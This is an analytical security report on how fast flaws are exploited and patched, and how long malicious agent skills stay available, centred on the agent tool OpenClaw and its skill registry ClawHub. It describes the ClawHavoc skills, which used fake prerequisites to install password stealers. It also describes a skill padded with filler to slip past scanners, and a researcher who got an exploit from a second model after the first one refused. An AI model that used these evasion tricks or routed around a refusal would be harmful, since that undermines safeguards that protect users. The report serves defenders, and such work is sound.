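Attempts greatly outnumbered successes. By 28 October GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts from a few hundred addresses and two successful attacks, both by the same attacker. These figures don't give a true success rate, because most of the sensors may not have been running vulnerable software. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that none of the attempts up to 23 October had succeeded. Much of the attack code in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions. The security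 company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the claim. SC Media UK describes a similar retraction by Palo Alto Networks, which had linked PHP2Shell to a break-in at a European government agency.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Greig that some companies use "exploitation" to mean careful attacks on chosen targets, probably by governments, while others count mass attempts with code that doesn't work. Hutchins had seen only the mass attempts. He also said people were scanning the whole internet for vulnerable servers, which would give attackers a list of targets as soon as a reliable method appeared. On 22 October Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones.

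Karimi's 35 successes came from a setup deliberately made easy to attack, so they prove that the attack can work but not that it works on ordinary servers. On 26 October, five days after the patch, SC Media UK found no widespread successful exploitation, although the number of attempts was still rising. For most owners, the interval that mattered was the time before a reliable attack became common, which was longer than the figure of −4 days implies.

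### From a hint to an attack

AI makes it easy to compare the old and new code after every change to a popular project. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) describes a case in which the developers of nginx, a widely used web server, released a fix on 24 March 2026. That same day, an automated tool that uses AI to read code changes detected the fix and produced code that crashed unpatched versions of nginx. No official notice had yet named the affected part. A crash is much less serious than a takeover, but the tool had already located the flawed code.

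Attackers may not even need the fix to work out an attack. Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, wrote on 23 August that agents could now produce an attack from just the rumour of a bug. The example was cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers and clients. Sapphire Livingstone had found a flaw in the library and helped fix it, according to *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* (2026). Madhavapeddy then opened a pull request, a public proposal to change the code. Within about ten minutes, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving requests that matched the flaw.

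The security newsletter tl;dr sec makes clear that the ten minutes began when the pull request was opened. Users waiting for the repaired version had nothing to install when the requests began. Madhavapeddy took the requests as evidence that automated programs monitor public repositories. That may be right, but scanners routinely try common weaknesses of this type on any website they can find. Without a record of how often the site received such requests on other days, the timing could be a coincidence.

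Madhavapeddy's other finding is more persuasive, because Madhavapeddy's own agents found the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, which would have allowed attacks well before the public patch (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Willison notes that Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. One company's safeguards thus gave little protection. However, Madhavapeddy knew the code and knew that the flaw was real. An outsider would also have to follow many false rumours, although checking them takes less effort when an agent does the work.

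AI can't explain most of the fall in Google's averages, however. The mean had already dropped from 63 days to −1 by 2024, when language models were much worse at this work. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Attackers' use of AI became more visible in 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. They had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it and may have stopped them. The exploit bypassed only the second step of a login, so the attacker still needed a valid password.

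The same Google report describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent an AI model thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test attack code. Such work could shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Mandiant's 2026 figures should help show whether it has, if Mandiant publishes more than the mean.

### The strain on secrecy before a fix

Developers who learn of a serious flaw often agree on an embargo, which keeps the flaw secret until a fix is ready. Embargoes work only if outsiders are unlikely to discover the flaw in the meantime. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes a Linux flaw whose fix was already visible in the public code. A security developer posted a link to the change without comment. Another person took the post as a sign that the change mattered, identified the flaw and published working attack code on 7 May 2026, five days before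 the embargo was due to end.

Some maintainers now want to end embargoes on flaws that AI helped find. A proposal on a security mailing list archived by Openwall (2026) is to assume that anyone else could easily find such a flaw, so secrecy achieves nothing. Linux kernel developers and makers of software for looking up internet addresses have taken similar positions. Filippo Valsorda (2026), who develops open-source cryptography software, agrees that confidentiality matters much less than it did. He argues that language models are as good as almost any security researcher and that both attackers and maintainers can run them. On this view, the scarce resource is the time to work out which reported problems are real.

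PHP2Shell supports both sides of this argument. Three teams found the same flaw within about two weeks, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found it too. But the flaw stayed secret from 11 August until the identifiers leaked on 20 October, and the earliest known attempt to exploit it came 67 days into that period. Publishing everything in August would have exposed millions of servers before a fix existed. A shorter embargo would probably have been better, but the developers needed time to write a fix that didn't break other software.

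The rise in security reports makes shorter embargoes difficult. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to and from online storage. In a comment that Willison quotes, Craig-Wood said the project had received about 20 reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days but was now taking three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood had to release fixes without them.

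This delay also distorts the statistics. If a fix comes out on day 0, the first attack happens on day 10 and the CVE entry appears on day 25, the time to exploit is +10 days counted from the fix and −15 days counted from the entry. A growing backlog could therefore make attackers look faster in any study that counts from the CVE entry.

### Software for running AI

The closest measured case to an agent tool is LMDeploy, open-source software for running language models on one's own servers. The developers published a security notice on GitHub on 21 April, and at 03:35 UTC the next day an attacker tried to exploit the flaw on a honeypot belonging to the security company Sysdig. The attacker's visit lasted eight minutes. According to infosecge's *lmdeploy ai inference patch window*, the attempt came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the notice, when nobody had published attack code.

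A single honeypot can't establish how soon attackers would reach a typical LMDeploy server, and other attackers may have started earlier elsewhere. But someone attacked this one within half a day, even though LMDeploy is a specialist product.

If an attack on OpenClaw began 12.5 hours after a fix came out, and the daily version checks were spread evenly around the clock, about 48% of installations would not yet have detected the fix.

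## How long fixes take to be written and installed

For most serious flaws, developers now write a fix much faster than users install it. Every copy is vulnerable until the developers publish the fix, and each copy stays vulnerable until its user installs it, which some users never do.

### OpenClaw's fixes

OpenClaw's maintainers took about three days to fix one of the two flaws that drew the most attention and about one day to fix the other. The three-day fix was for the one-click flaw, CVE-2026-25253. According to Ethiack's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, the security company started running an automated hacking agent against a live Gateway at 13:21 UTC on 26 January, and the agent had confirmed the flaw by 15:05. Ethiack also sent the maintainers a proposed fix, which probably saved them time. They released the repaired version, 2026.1.29, on 29 January.

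Users had three days to update before depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) published full details of the attack on 1 February. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), dates from 22:34 UTC the same day, and the US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), gives the same date. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) instead gives 3 February, the date of SecurityWeek's article, as the date the flaw became public, which would have given users five days.

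Some reports also confuse this flaw with others. Techzine lists two more serious flaws that the same release fixed, one in the Mac app and one in the sandbox. The project's advisory (a public notice about a flaw) covers only the one-click flaw, in which OpenClaw's control page accepted a Gateway address from a link and sent the user's access token there. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) reproduces the advisory. The fixed page asks the user before it connects to a new address.

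A month later the company Oasis Security reported a related flaw called ClawJacked. Any web page could open a connection to a Gateway on the visitor's computer, because browsers don't block connections of that type (The Hacker News, 2026). The Gateway then approved new devices without asking, because the connection was local. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the maintainers released a fix within 24 hours. But depthfirst's attack in January had already used a web page to reach the local Gateway. The January fix seems to have dealt with the leaked token but left part of the wider problem in place.

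Another flaw exposed the Gateway's login details in the browser's address bar. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26505 · Npm · Openclaw* dates the corrected code to 7 March and the release to 8 March. The notice in GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) followed on 9 March.

| Flaw | Time to produce the fix | Fixed version released | Details public |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-click flaw | About 3 days from discovery | 29 January 2026 | 1 February |
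| ClawJacked | Under 24 hours from the report | 26 February | 26 February |
| Login details in browser addresses | Not stated | 8 March | 9 March |

Oasis Security published its account of ClawJacked on the day the fix came out, so only people who updated within hours had installed it before the publicity.

These three cases can't show how long a typical OpenClaw fix takes, because researchers and journalists pay most attention to unusual flaws. OpenClaw has had many other flaws. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 629 OpenClaw advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026, the most for any project. TensorFlow, a much older machine-learning library, had 421.

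### Fixes across npm

Developers of npm packages have become much more likely to publish a fix at all. *x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) collected advisories for four common types of flaw and tested which ones it could reproduce. Among those it reproduced, the share without a recorded patch fell from 44% in 2021 to 6% in the first seven months of 2026.

Some of this improvement may reflect a shift in advisories toward larger packages, which are more likely to have active maintainers than tiny packages written years ago. The median vulnerable package had fewer than 300 lines of code in 2021 and 20,600 in 2026. OpenClaw alone received 56 of the 2026 advisories, and counting each package only once lowers that year's median to 6,100.

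The gap between a patch and its advisory has also shrunk. In 2021 the median patch came out 64 days before the advisory, and since 2023 the yearly median has been between one and five days. This interval doesn't show how long developers took to write the fix. People who updated routinely in 2021 often had the fix weeks before an advisory drew attention to the flaw. Today they have only a few days to update before the advisory, but they learn sooner that the update is urgent.

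Some published fixes don't work. Afonso and colleagues ran their attack code against the patched versions and found that 94 of 947 patches didn't stop it. They could not install or obtain another 41. A survey that only checks version numbers would count machines with the 94 failed patches as safe.

### The wait for a warning

Many companies rely on automatic alerts to learn that a component they use needs a fix. GitHub sends these alerts only after its staff review the advisory. According to OSV, they reviewed the advisory for the one-click flaw late on 2 February, four days after the fix and about a day after the details came out.

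Reviews have since become slower. The main route is for a project to publish an advisory on its own GitHub page. Segal and colleagues found that the median wait for review on this route was 0.4 days for advisories from July 2022 to August 2025. For a more recent group, mostly from 2026, the median was 6.0 days. The queue began to grow in May 2026. GitHub's database gained 10,492 reviewed advisories between January and late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous full years.

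The slowdown affects companies that have built OpenClaw into their products more than it affects home users, whose copies check for a new version every day.

### The half-life of a flaw

The simplest model of patch uptake assumes that users repair a constant fraction of the remaining vulnerable machines each day. The number still vulnerable after t days is then

V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where V₀ is the number at the start and h is the half-life in days. If 10,000 machines are vulnerable and the half-life is 10 days, 5,000 remain after 10 days, 2,500 after 20 and 1,250 after 30. As with the doubling time, two counts taken t days apart give the half-life:

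h = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(V₀ ÷ V(t))

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* provides data to test the model. Qualys, which sells software that finds and repairs vulnerable machines, analysed more than a billion repair records from over 10,000 organisations. The table gives its results for critical KEV flaws in 2025, with the half-life calculated for each interval.

| Days after KEV listing | Share of machines still vulnerable | Half-life since the previous row |
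|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.2% | |
| 7 | 63.0% | 16 days |
| 21 | 33.1% | 15 days |
| 90 | 11.9% | 47 days |

The formula fits the first three weeks well, with a half-life of about 16 days, but patching then slows. If the half-life had stayed at 16 days, under 2% of the machines would still have been vulnerable on day 90, but the actual share was about seven times that.

A long tail like this appears when a population contains groups that update at different speeds. Suppose that, of every 100 machines, owners had repaired 15 before the listing, 70 had a half-life of 11 days, and the remaining 15 had a half-life of 240 days:

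V(t) = 70 × 2^(−t/11) + 15 × 2^(−t/240)

This gives 85 vulnerable machines at the start, 60 after a week, 33 after three weeks and 12 after 90 days, close to what Qualys measured. Other combinations would fit about as well, so the two groups are only an illustration. In this example, nearly all the machines still vulnerable at day 90 belong to the slow group, and about 5 of the original 100 would still be vulnerable after a year, which a forecast based on the first three weeks would miss.

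Comparing the mean repair time with the median is another way to test the simple formula. If the formula held exactly, the mean would be 1.44 times the median. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework for Java programs, Qualys reports a median of 49 days and a mean of 266, a ratio of 5.4. For a flaw in the Windows print system, the ratio was 4.8. The machines that take longest to fix raise the mean much more than the median, so an organisation that reports only its median may look safer than it is.

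Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool, shows how long some machines can go unpatched. In Qualys's data, the average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines at first. Roughly 170 remained 23 days after disclosure, 65 after 91 days and 15 after a year. From day 91 to the end of that year, the number halved about every 130 days, even though almost everyone responsible for a Windows computer could have installed the fix by day 91.

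Repair time depends heavily on the type of machine. Qualys found median repair times of under 14 days for laptops, desktops and similar devices, which companies usually update with automated tools. For servers and network equipment, the median was often several months, because repairs may need manual work or interrupt a service. OpenClaw is hard to place in either group. Someone running one copy on a laptop can update it without anyone's approval, but someone who has forgotten about a copy on a rented server gets no reminder to update it.

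Qualys has a commercial reason to stress how slow manual repairs are. Its customers pay to find vulnerable machines, so they may well repair them faster than the average owner, in which case repairs are generally slower than its figures show. Qualys also starts counting when a vulnerability is added to the KEV list, when many fixes have already been out for some time, so the half-lives don't describe the first days after a patch is released.

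### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

The fix for Heartbleed spread much faster at first. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that encrypts web traffic, that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014, together with a fix. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues tested popular websites for the flaw by sending them harmless messages. They estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. The share was 11% two days after disclosure and still about 3% nearly two months later.

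The half-life was therefore between 0.9 and 1.8 days at the start, and about a month afterwards. The early response was fast partly because Heartbleed was front-page news and professional administrators ran most of the popular sites. Few flaws in agent tools will get the same response.

Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether warning operators directly would get more of the remaining vulnerable machines fixed. They found the operators of about 150,000 such machines and emailed a randomly chosen half of them first. Of the machines whose operators had received the email, 39.5% were soon safe, compared with 26.8% of the others. Because the half was chosen at random, the emails probably caused the difference, though most of the warned operators had not yet acted.

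An attacker who had copied a site's private encryption key could still use it after the site installed the patch. Only about 10% of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates within a month, and some of those reused the same key. Similarly, an attacker who had used OpenClaw's one-click flaw to copy an access token might be able to keep using it after the update, so depthfirst advised users who suspected a leak to replace their tokens as well.

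Log4Shell, from December 2021, was slower to repair because the flaw was in Log4j, a component that developers build into other Java software. A week after disclosure, James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages, most of which used Log4j only through another package. Developers had to wait for fixes to the components they relied on, and users had to wait for those developers to update their products. People who run OpenClaw itself can update it directly, but users of a fork or of a product built on OpenClaw also have to wait for its developers to adopt the fix.

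### Organisations rarely finish the job

Verizon's annual report on data breaches shows worse results than the Qualys curve. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix had risen to 43 days.

Qualys's records show that 88% of machines were safe within 90 days. This figure probably differs from Verizon's because Qualys counts machines, while Verizon counts flaws that an organisation has completely dealt with. If an organisation has ten affected machines, and each independently has an 88% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is 0.88^10, or 28%. Real machines aren't independent, but the example shows that both figures can be right. One vulnerable server may be enough for an attacker to get in, so Verizon's measure is closer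 to an organisation's risk.

Qualys's records and Verizon's 2026 report both show a decline in how quickly flaws are fixed. In Qualys's records, the share of critical KEV flaws still open after a week rose from 56% in 2022 to 63% in 2025. The workload also grew, from 73 million repairs to 473 million, partly because the records covered more organisations. Qualys worked with Verizon on the 2026 report, so the two declines aren't independent evidence.

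### What is known about OpenClaw's users

SecurityScorecard's scan in February 2026 is the closest thing to a measurement of patch uptake for OpenClaw. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard found 12,812 instances open to remote takeover, and that most of all the instances it found ran versions older than 2026.1.29, the release with the fixes.

The 12,812 instances are 32% of the study's total of 40,214, or 45% if divided by its 28,663 internet addresses. Both percentages seem low given the statement that most instances ran older versions, all of which should have lacked the fixes. SecurityScorecard may have counted only the instances it could confirm as vulnerable.

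The scan can't be used to estimate a half-life either, because the number of instances was growing so fast. People who installed OpenClaw after 29 January normally got the repaired version, so the vulnerable share would have fallen even if no existing user had updated. If all 21,639 instances that Censys found on 31 January were vulnerable, none were repaired, and every later instance was safe, the vulnerable share would have dropped to 54% by the time SecurityScorecard counted 40,214. This is only a rough check, because the two companies counted differently, but it means that a majority on old versions is compatible with almost no patching among early users. To measure uptake properly, a scanning company would have to scan the same machines repeatedly and record their versions each time.

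The scan also missed many people at risk from the one-click flaw, which worked even on Gateways not exposed to the internet. According to depthfirst, most users run OpenClaw without exposing it.

### How much automatic updates help

Web browsers are a good comparison because millions of people use them under different update systems. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009), Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei used Google's web server logs to measure what share of active users had the latest version of their browser three weeks after its release. The half-lives below follow from those shares if the simple formula holds.

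| Browser in 2009 | Share on the latest version after 21 days | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 97% | 4 days |
| Firefox | 85% | 8 days |
| Safari | 53% | 19 days |
| Opera | 24% | 53 days |

Chrome installed updates silently, while Opera's users had to install the whole program again. The ranking fits the idea that less effort leads to faster updates, but other differences also mattered. For example, some Safari updates required a recent version of the operating system. The logs left out people who had stopped using their browsers. A forgotten OpenClaw server, by contrast, may stay online and vulnerable for months.

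These browsers have all changed since 2009, but the comparison is still useful for agent tools. OpenClaw's automatic updater is off by default, so its half-life is unlikely to be as short as Chrome's. Turning the updater on by default could cut the early half-life from weeks to days.

### The three-day deadline for US agencies

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders US federal civilian agencies to repair the most dangerous flaws within three days. It replaces an earlier rule that, according to Tenable, gave agencies 14 days for most flaws in the KEV catalogue and six months for older ones. A listing in the catalogue is now one of four considerations. *BOD 26-04* (2026) phrases them as questions, and the one-click flaw in OpenClaw is an example of how they apply.

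| CISA's question | Answer for the one-click flaw |
|---|---|
| Is the vulnerable machine publicly exposed? | Depends on the installation |
| Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? | CISA knew only of demonstration code on 3 February |
| Can an attacker automate every step of the attack? | No |
| Does the attacker gain partial or total control? | Total |

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions, and each agency has to work out for itself which of its machines are exposed. The four answers allow 16 combinations, which Tenable sorts into five levels of urgency:

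| Time allowed | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for an earlier break-in | The flaw is in the KEV catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | The flaw isn't in the catalogue, but the machine is exposed and an automated attack would give total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several dangerous ones outside it |
| 60 days | The machine isn't exposed, and an automated attack would give only partial control |
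| Until the next system upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

Accounts differ on which flaws get the three-day deadline. According to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*, a flaw has to meet three of the four criteria, while the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes a flaw that meets all four. Both describe cases that would qualify, but according to Tenable's fuller account, a KEV listing and total control are enough, even on a machine that isn't exposed.

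A patch stops new attackers from using a flaw but doesn't remove one who is already inside, as Heartbleed showed. CISA (2026) therefore requires agencies, in certain cases, to check whether someone compromised the machine before the patch was installed.

Three days is very fast compared with the measured patching rates. For 95% of machines to be safe by then, the number of vulnerable machines would have to halve about every 17 hours, faster than in even the first two days of Heartbleed. In Qualys's data, about three-quarters of machines would still be vulnerable three days after a KEV listing. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that these are calendar days, so a flaw that becomes urgent on a Friday has to be fixed by Monday. Wiley's lawyers call the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and note that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch.

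CISA expects agencies to meet the three-day deadline because few flaws will be urgent enough to require it. According to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*, CISA analyzed one large agency and found that only 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day category, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. An agency that can postpone most of its repairs has more staff available for the urgent ones, so it may fix those faster than average repair times from earlier years suggest. Chris Butera of CISA told reporters that CISA had decided against a 24-hour deadline because it thought agencies could meet a three-day one. runZero counted 31 KEV entries that already had three-day deadlines when the directive came out, so CISA also had some experience with short deadlines.

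According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, agencies had to update their policies by 7 August 2026 and must follow the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. Approved cloud providers must meet FedRAMP's matching rules from the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. A provider may sometimes gain time before it installs the patch by making a flaw impossible to reach or to attack automatically.

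Under these rules, a federal agency that found the one-click flaw on its machines would probably have had more than three days to fix it, because CISA knew of no real attacks and judged that attackers couldn't automate every step. A single confirmed attack could have led CISA to add the flaw to the KEV catalogue, which would have given the agency three days to update OpenClaw and check for a break-in. The directive doesn't apply to private users, who can leave the old version running for as long as they like.

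## How long malicious packages and skills stay available

A registry's moderators can remove a malicious skill for everyone at once, so a takedown can be much faster than patching. But somebody first has to recognise the skill as malicious and tell the moderators. The time a skill stays available is the sum of three intervals:

T = T(detection) + T(report) + T(removal)

The detection interval runs from the upload until someone recognises the skill as malicious. The report interval runs from then until the host receives a report, and the removal interval runs from the report until nobody can download the skill.

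### The ClawHavoc campaign

*ClawHavoc*, an analysis by the Chinese security company Antiy, dates the start of the best-documented attack on ClawHub to 27 January 2026, when someone uploaded a fake trading bot for the betting site Polymarket. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) counts 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January and 386 between 31 January and 2 February. The two counts probably overlap, because the per-account breakdown of the 386 includes a publisher whose skills date from the first wave. One account, hightower6eu, published 354 of the 386.

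Most of these skills worked the same way. A user who wanted a YouTube summariser, for example, found professional-looking instructions whose "Prerequisites" section required a helper program. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal, and Windows users had to open a password-protected archive. Either step installed a program that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The password kept antivirus scanners from looking inside the archive, and the skill itself contained almost no code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that when one of hightower6eu's skills was examined on 2 February, no antivirus engine flagged it.

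The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, and sent the full list to ClawHub's security team. Koi published its findings on 1 February, five days after the first upload and about a day after the largest wave.

The removal date is less certain. According to an advisory on GitHub dated 3 February and cited by Antiy, the skills had been removed by hand. If so, most of them were available for about three days, and the earliest for about a week. But OpenSourceMalware, which updated its post on 2 and 3 February, found the vast majority still in the project's GitHub repository of skills. Both reports can be true, because the takedown from ClawHub's catalogue, where OpenSourceMalware lists hightower6eu's account as deleted, didn't remove the copies on GitHub.

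OpenSourceMalware had contacted the maintainers several times by email and social media. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, Steinberger replied that he had too much to do to address the issue. Outsiders had already found and reported the skills, so the response was limited by the number of people available to act.

### Why the counts kept growing

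On 5 February, Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts in ClawHub's history. Koi's count reached 824 on 16 February, when the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) later collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 in a snapshot dated 20 April.

Some of the growth was real, since attackers kept uploading, but part of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as one skill. Antiy attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu and 390 to the second-largest account, sakaen736jih. *From Instructions to Exploits* attributes about half as many skills to each account, 354 and 198. Antiy may have counted several versions of a skill separately. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, also counts a skill again if someone republishes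 it under a new name or account, as attackers often do.

*From Instructions to Exploits* found that only 23 of its 627 skills were still identifiable in the registry on 15 July. The April snapshot probably included archived copies, since 354 of the 627 skills came from hightower6eu, an account that was gone from ClawHub by early February. The nearly three months between the snapshot and 15 July therefore can't be used as a takedown time.

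### What ClawHub changed

Steinberger's first response was to add a reporting button. According to documentation quoted by The Hacker News (2026), ClawHub would automatically hide a skill after more than three users had reported it, and each user could have up to 20 active reports. This is slow against a mass upload. Hiding all 354 of hightower6eu's skills would have taken 1,416 reports from at least 71 people, whereas a moderator could ban the account in one step.

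ClawHub did little to screen new accounts. Publishers needed only a GitHub account at least a week old, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that nothing distinguished the 12 attacking accounts from honest newcomers in advance. Later rules in OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* let moderators place a publisher on hold, which keeps future uploads hidden until someone has reviewed the problem.

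The larger change was automatic scanning, which Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates to 7 February. In OpenClaw's description of the process, ClawHub bundles each new skill into a file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. If VirusTotal has already analysed a file with that hash, it returns the existing verdict immediately. Otherwise it scans the file and uses a language model to assess what the skill does. ClawHub approves benign skills, keeps suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day in case a skill that looked clean turns out to be harmful.

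Scanning can cut detection time from days to minutes, but only for skills that the scanner recognises as malicious. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. One of them, omnicogg, contained a simple command that installed a password stealer, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, yet Unit 42 could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. Two other skills, published on 17 May, used almost the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, and one had passed ClawHub's automatic audit.

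| Skills | Uploaded in 2026 | Disclosed | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First skill in ClawHavoc | 27 January | 1 February | Probably removed by 3 February |
| Main wave of ClawHavoc | 31 January to 2 February | From 1 February | Mostly removed by 3 February |
| 60 packages from the account moonshine-100rze | Not stated | 5 February | Still available on 5 February |
| omnicogg | Not stated | March | Available in mid-May, later deleted |

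After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them all and banned the accounts. The omnicogg case shows why public disclosure is not a substitute for reporting a skill to ClawHub. Either nobody told ClawHub in March, or someone did and the report did not lead to removal. The available sources don't show which.

### What removal cannot undo

Removing a skill from a catalogue doesn't delete the copies in users' workspaces. One skill described by Unit 42, money-radar, posed as a financial adviser. Each time someone used it, it downloaded a list of products from its operator's website and recommended them through links that earned the operator commission. The operator could change the recommendations after the skill was installed, and removing it from ClawHub would not have prevented this.

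Deleting a malicious skill may not be enough to protect the user. Some ClawHavoc skills were disguised as automatic updaters and created a scheduled task that kept contacting the attackers' server even after the user removed the skill. A victim would also have to delete the data-stealing malware and replace every password and key it might have copied.

Other hosts can help at this stage. *MalSkillBench* found that 607 of its 703 skills, or 86%, relied on a fake prerequisite, which attackers usually stored outside ClawHub. If GitHub or a text-sharing site removes the program or command, the skill becomes harmless to users who haven't followed the instructions. But the main ClawHavoc server was still active more than three months after its disclosure, and the attackers behind the May skills had set up a different one.

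Koi offers a skill called Clawdex that checks a user's installed skills against a list of known malicious ones. It can detect copies that ClawHub's daily scans can't reach, but only for users who know about Clawdex and are willing to trust another third-party skill.

### How well the scanners work

Xiong and Zhang tested ClawHub's three scanners. One uses a language model, one uses static analysis to look for risky patterns in the files, and the third is VirusTotal. In June 2026, all three had returned a clear verdict on 61,990 of the 65,175 listed skills. Their verdicts differed on 23,702 of those 61,990 skills (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, and all three flagged 446.

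Xiong and Zhang count a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. Nearly all the flags were suspicious ratings, which add only a warning under OpenClaw's February policy. The language-model scanner rated 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal rated 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

To find out which scanner was right, two people with security experience independently examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' output, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 should be flagged and 111 should not. The sample was chosen to include many skills that at least one scanner had flagged, so the results below are weighted to match the pool it came from.

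| Scanner | Sensitivity: share of skills deserving a flag that it flagged | Precision: share of its flags that were deserved | Specificity: share of acceptable skills it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |

The most sensitive scanner missed almost four in ten of the skills that the reviewers would have flagged. The three scanners combined would still miss some, because the reviewers would have flagged 24.16% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

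The reviewers flagged anything that a person ought to look at, including privacy or financial concerns. This category is much broader than malware, so their flags don't mean that a quarter of ClawHub's apparently clean skills are malicious. The 180 skills also came from a pool of only 276, because Xiong and Zhang needed to match every file with an archive from 20 March. This requirement excluded more than 99% of the skills with three verdicts. Those that qualified may differ from the rest, so the percentages describe the pool and not the whole registry.

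*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on confirmed malware, the weakest of the methods compared missed up to 89% of malicious skills. The missed threats lay in ordinary-language instructions or in how several harmless-looking parts worked together.

False alarms also take up moderators' time. *From Instructions to Exploits* presents a scanner that was tested on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. On average, it caught 95% of the malicious skills, and about 80% of its flags were correct. On the full April snapshot of 66,157 skills, it produced 2,473 warnings, of which the researchers confirmed 627, or 25%. The share of correct flags fell mainly because half of the test set was malicious, compared with around 1% of the snapshot, so even a low error rate on benign skills produced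 more false alarms than genuine finds.

Checking a skill against the project it comes from can clear many of these alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Context Matters* that ClawHub's own scanners had marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious or worse by March. They checked 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and a GitHub repository to see whether the skill's behaviour fitted the surrounding project. For example, a skill that runs commands on a server looks dangerous in isolation but is normal in a project for managing servers. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

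The method works only if a skill belongs to a GitHub project. ClawHub stores skills itself, and publishers can upload a skill without a GitHub project, as many of the ClawHavoc accounts could have done. The 0.52% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of ClawHub skills that are malicious. An attacker who knows about the check could also build a convincing project around a skill. Still, the method would let moderators set aside thousands of warnings and look first at skills with no credible history.

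A skill with a good history can become malicious if an attacker takes over its repository. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that outsiders could take over, and skill catalogues still pointed to 121 skills in them. If an attacker replaced one of those skills, a scan at the time of the original upload would have found nothing wrong. The time the malicious version stayed available should be counted from the replacement, which might happen years after that upload.

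### Takedown times elsewhere

Older registries can remove malware quickly once their moderators have suitable tools. The Python Package Index (PyPI) received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. According to its review of that year, it dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took about four days.

PyPI's quarantine, introduced in 2024, makes fast action less risky because administrators can lift it if a report was wrong. Quarantine prevents people from installing the reported project and its owner from changing it. Of roughly 140 projects quarantined in the first months, administrators released one and removed the others.

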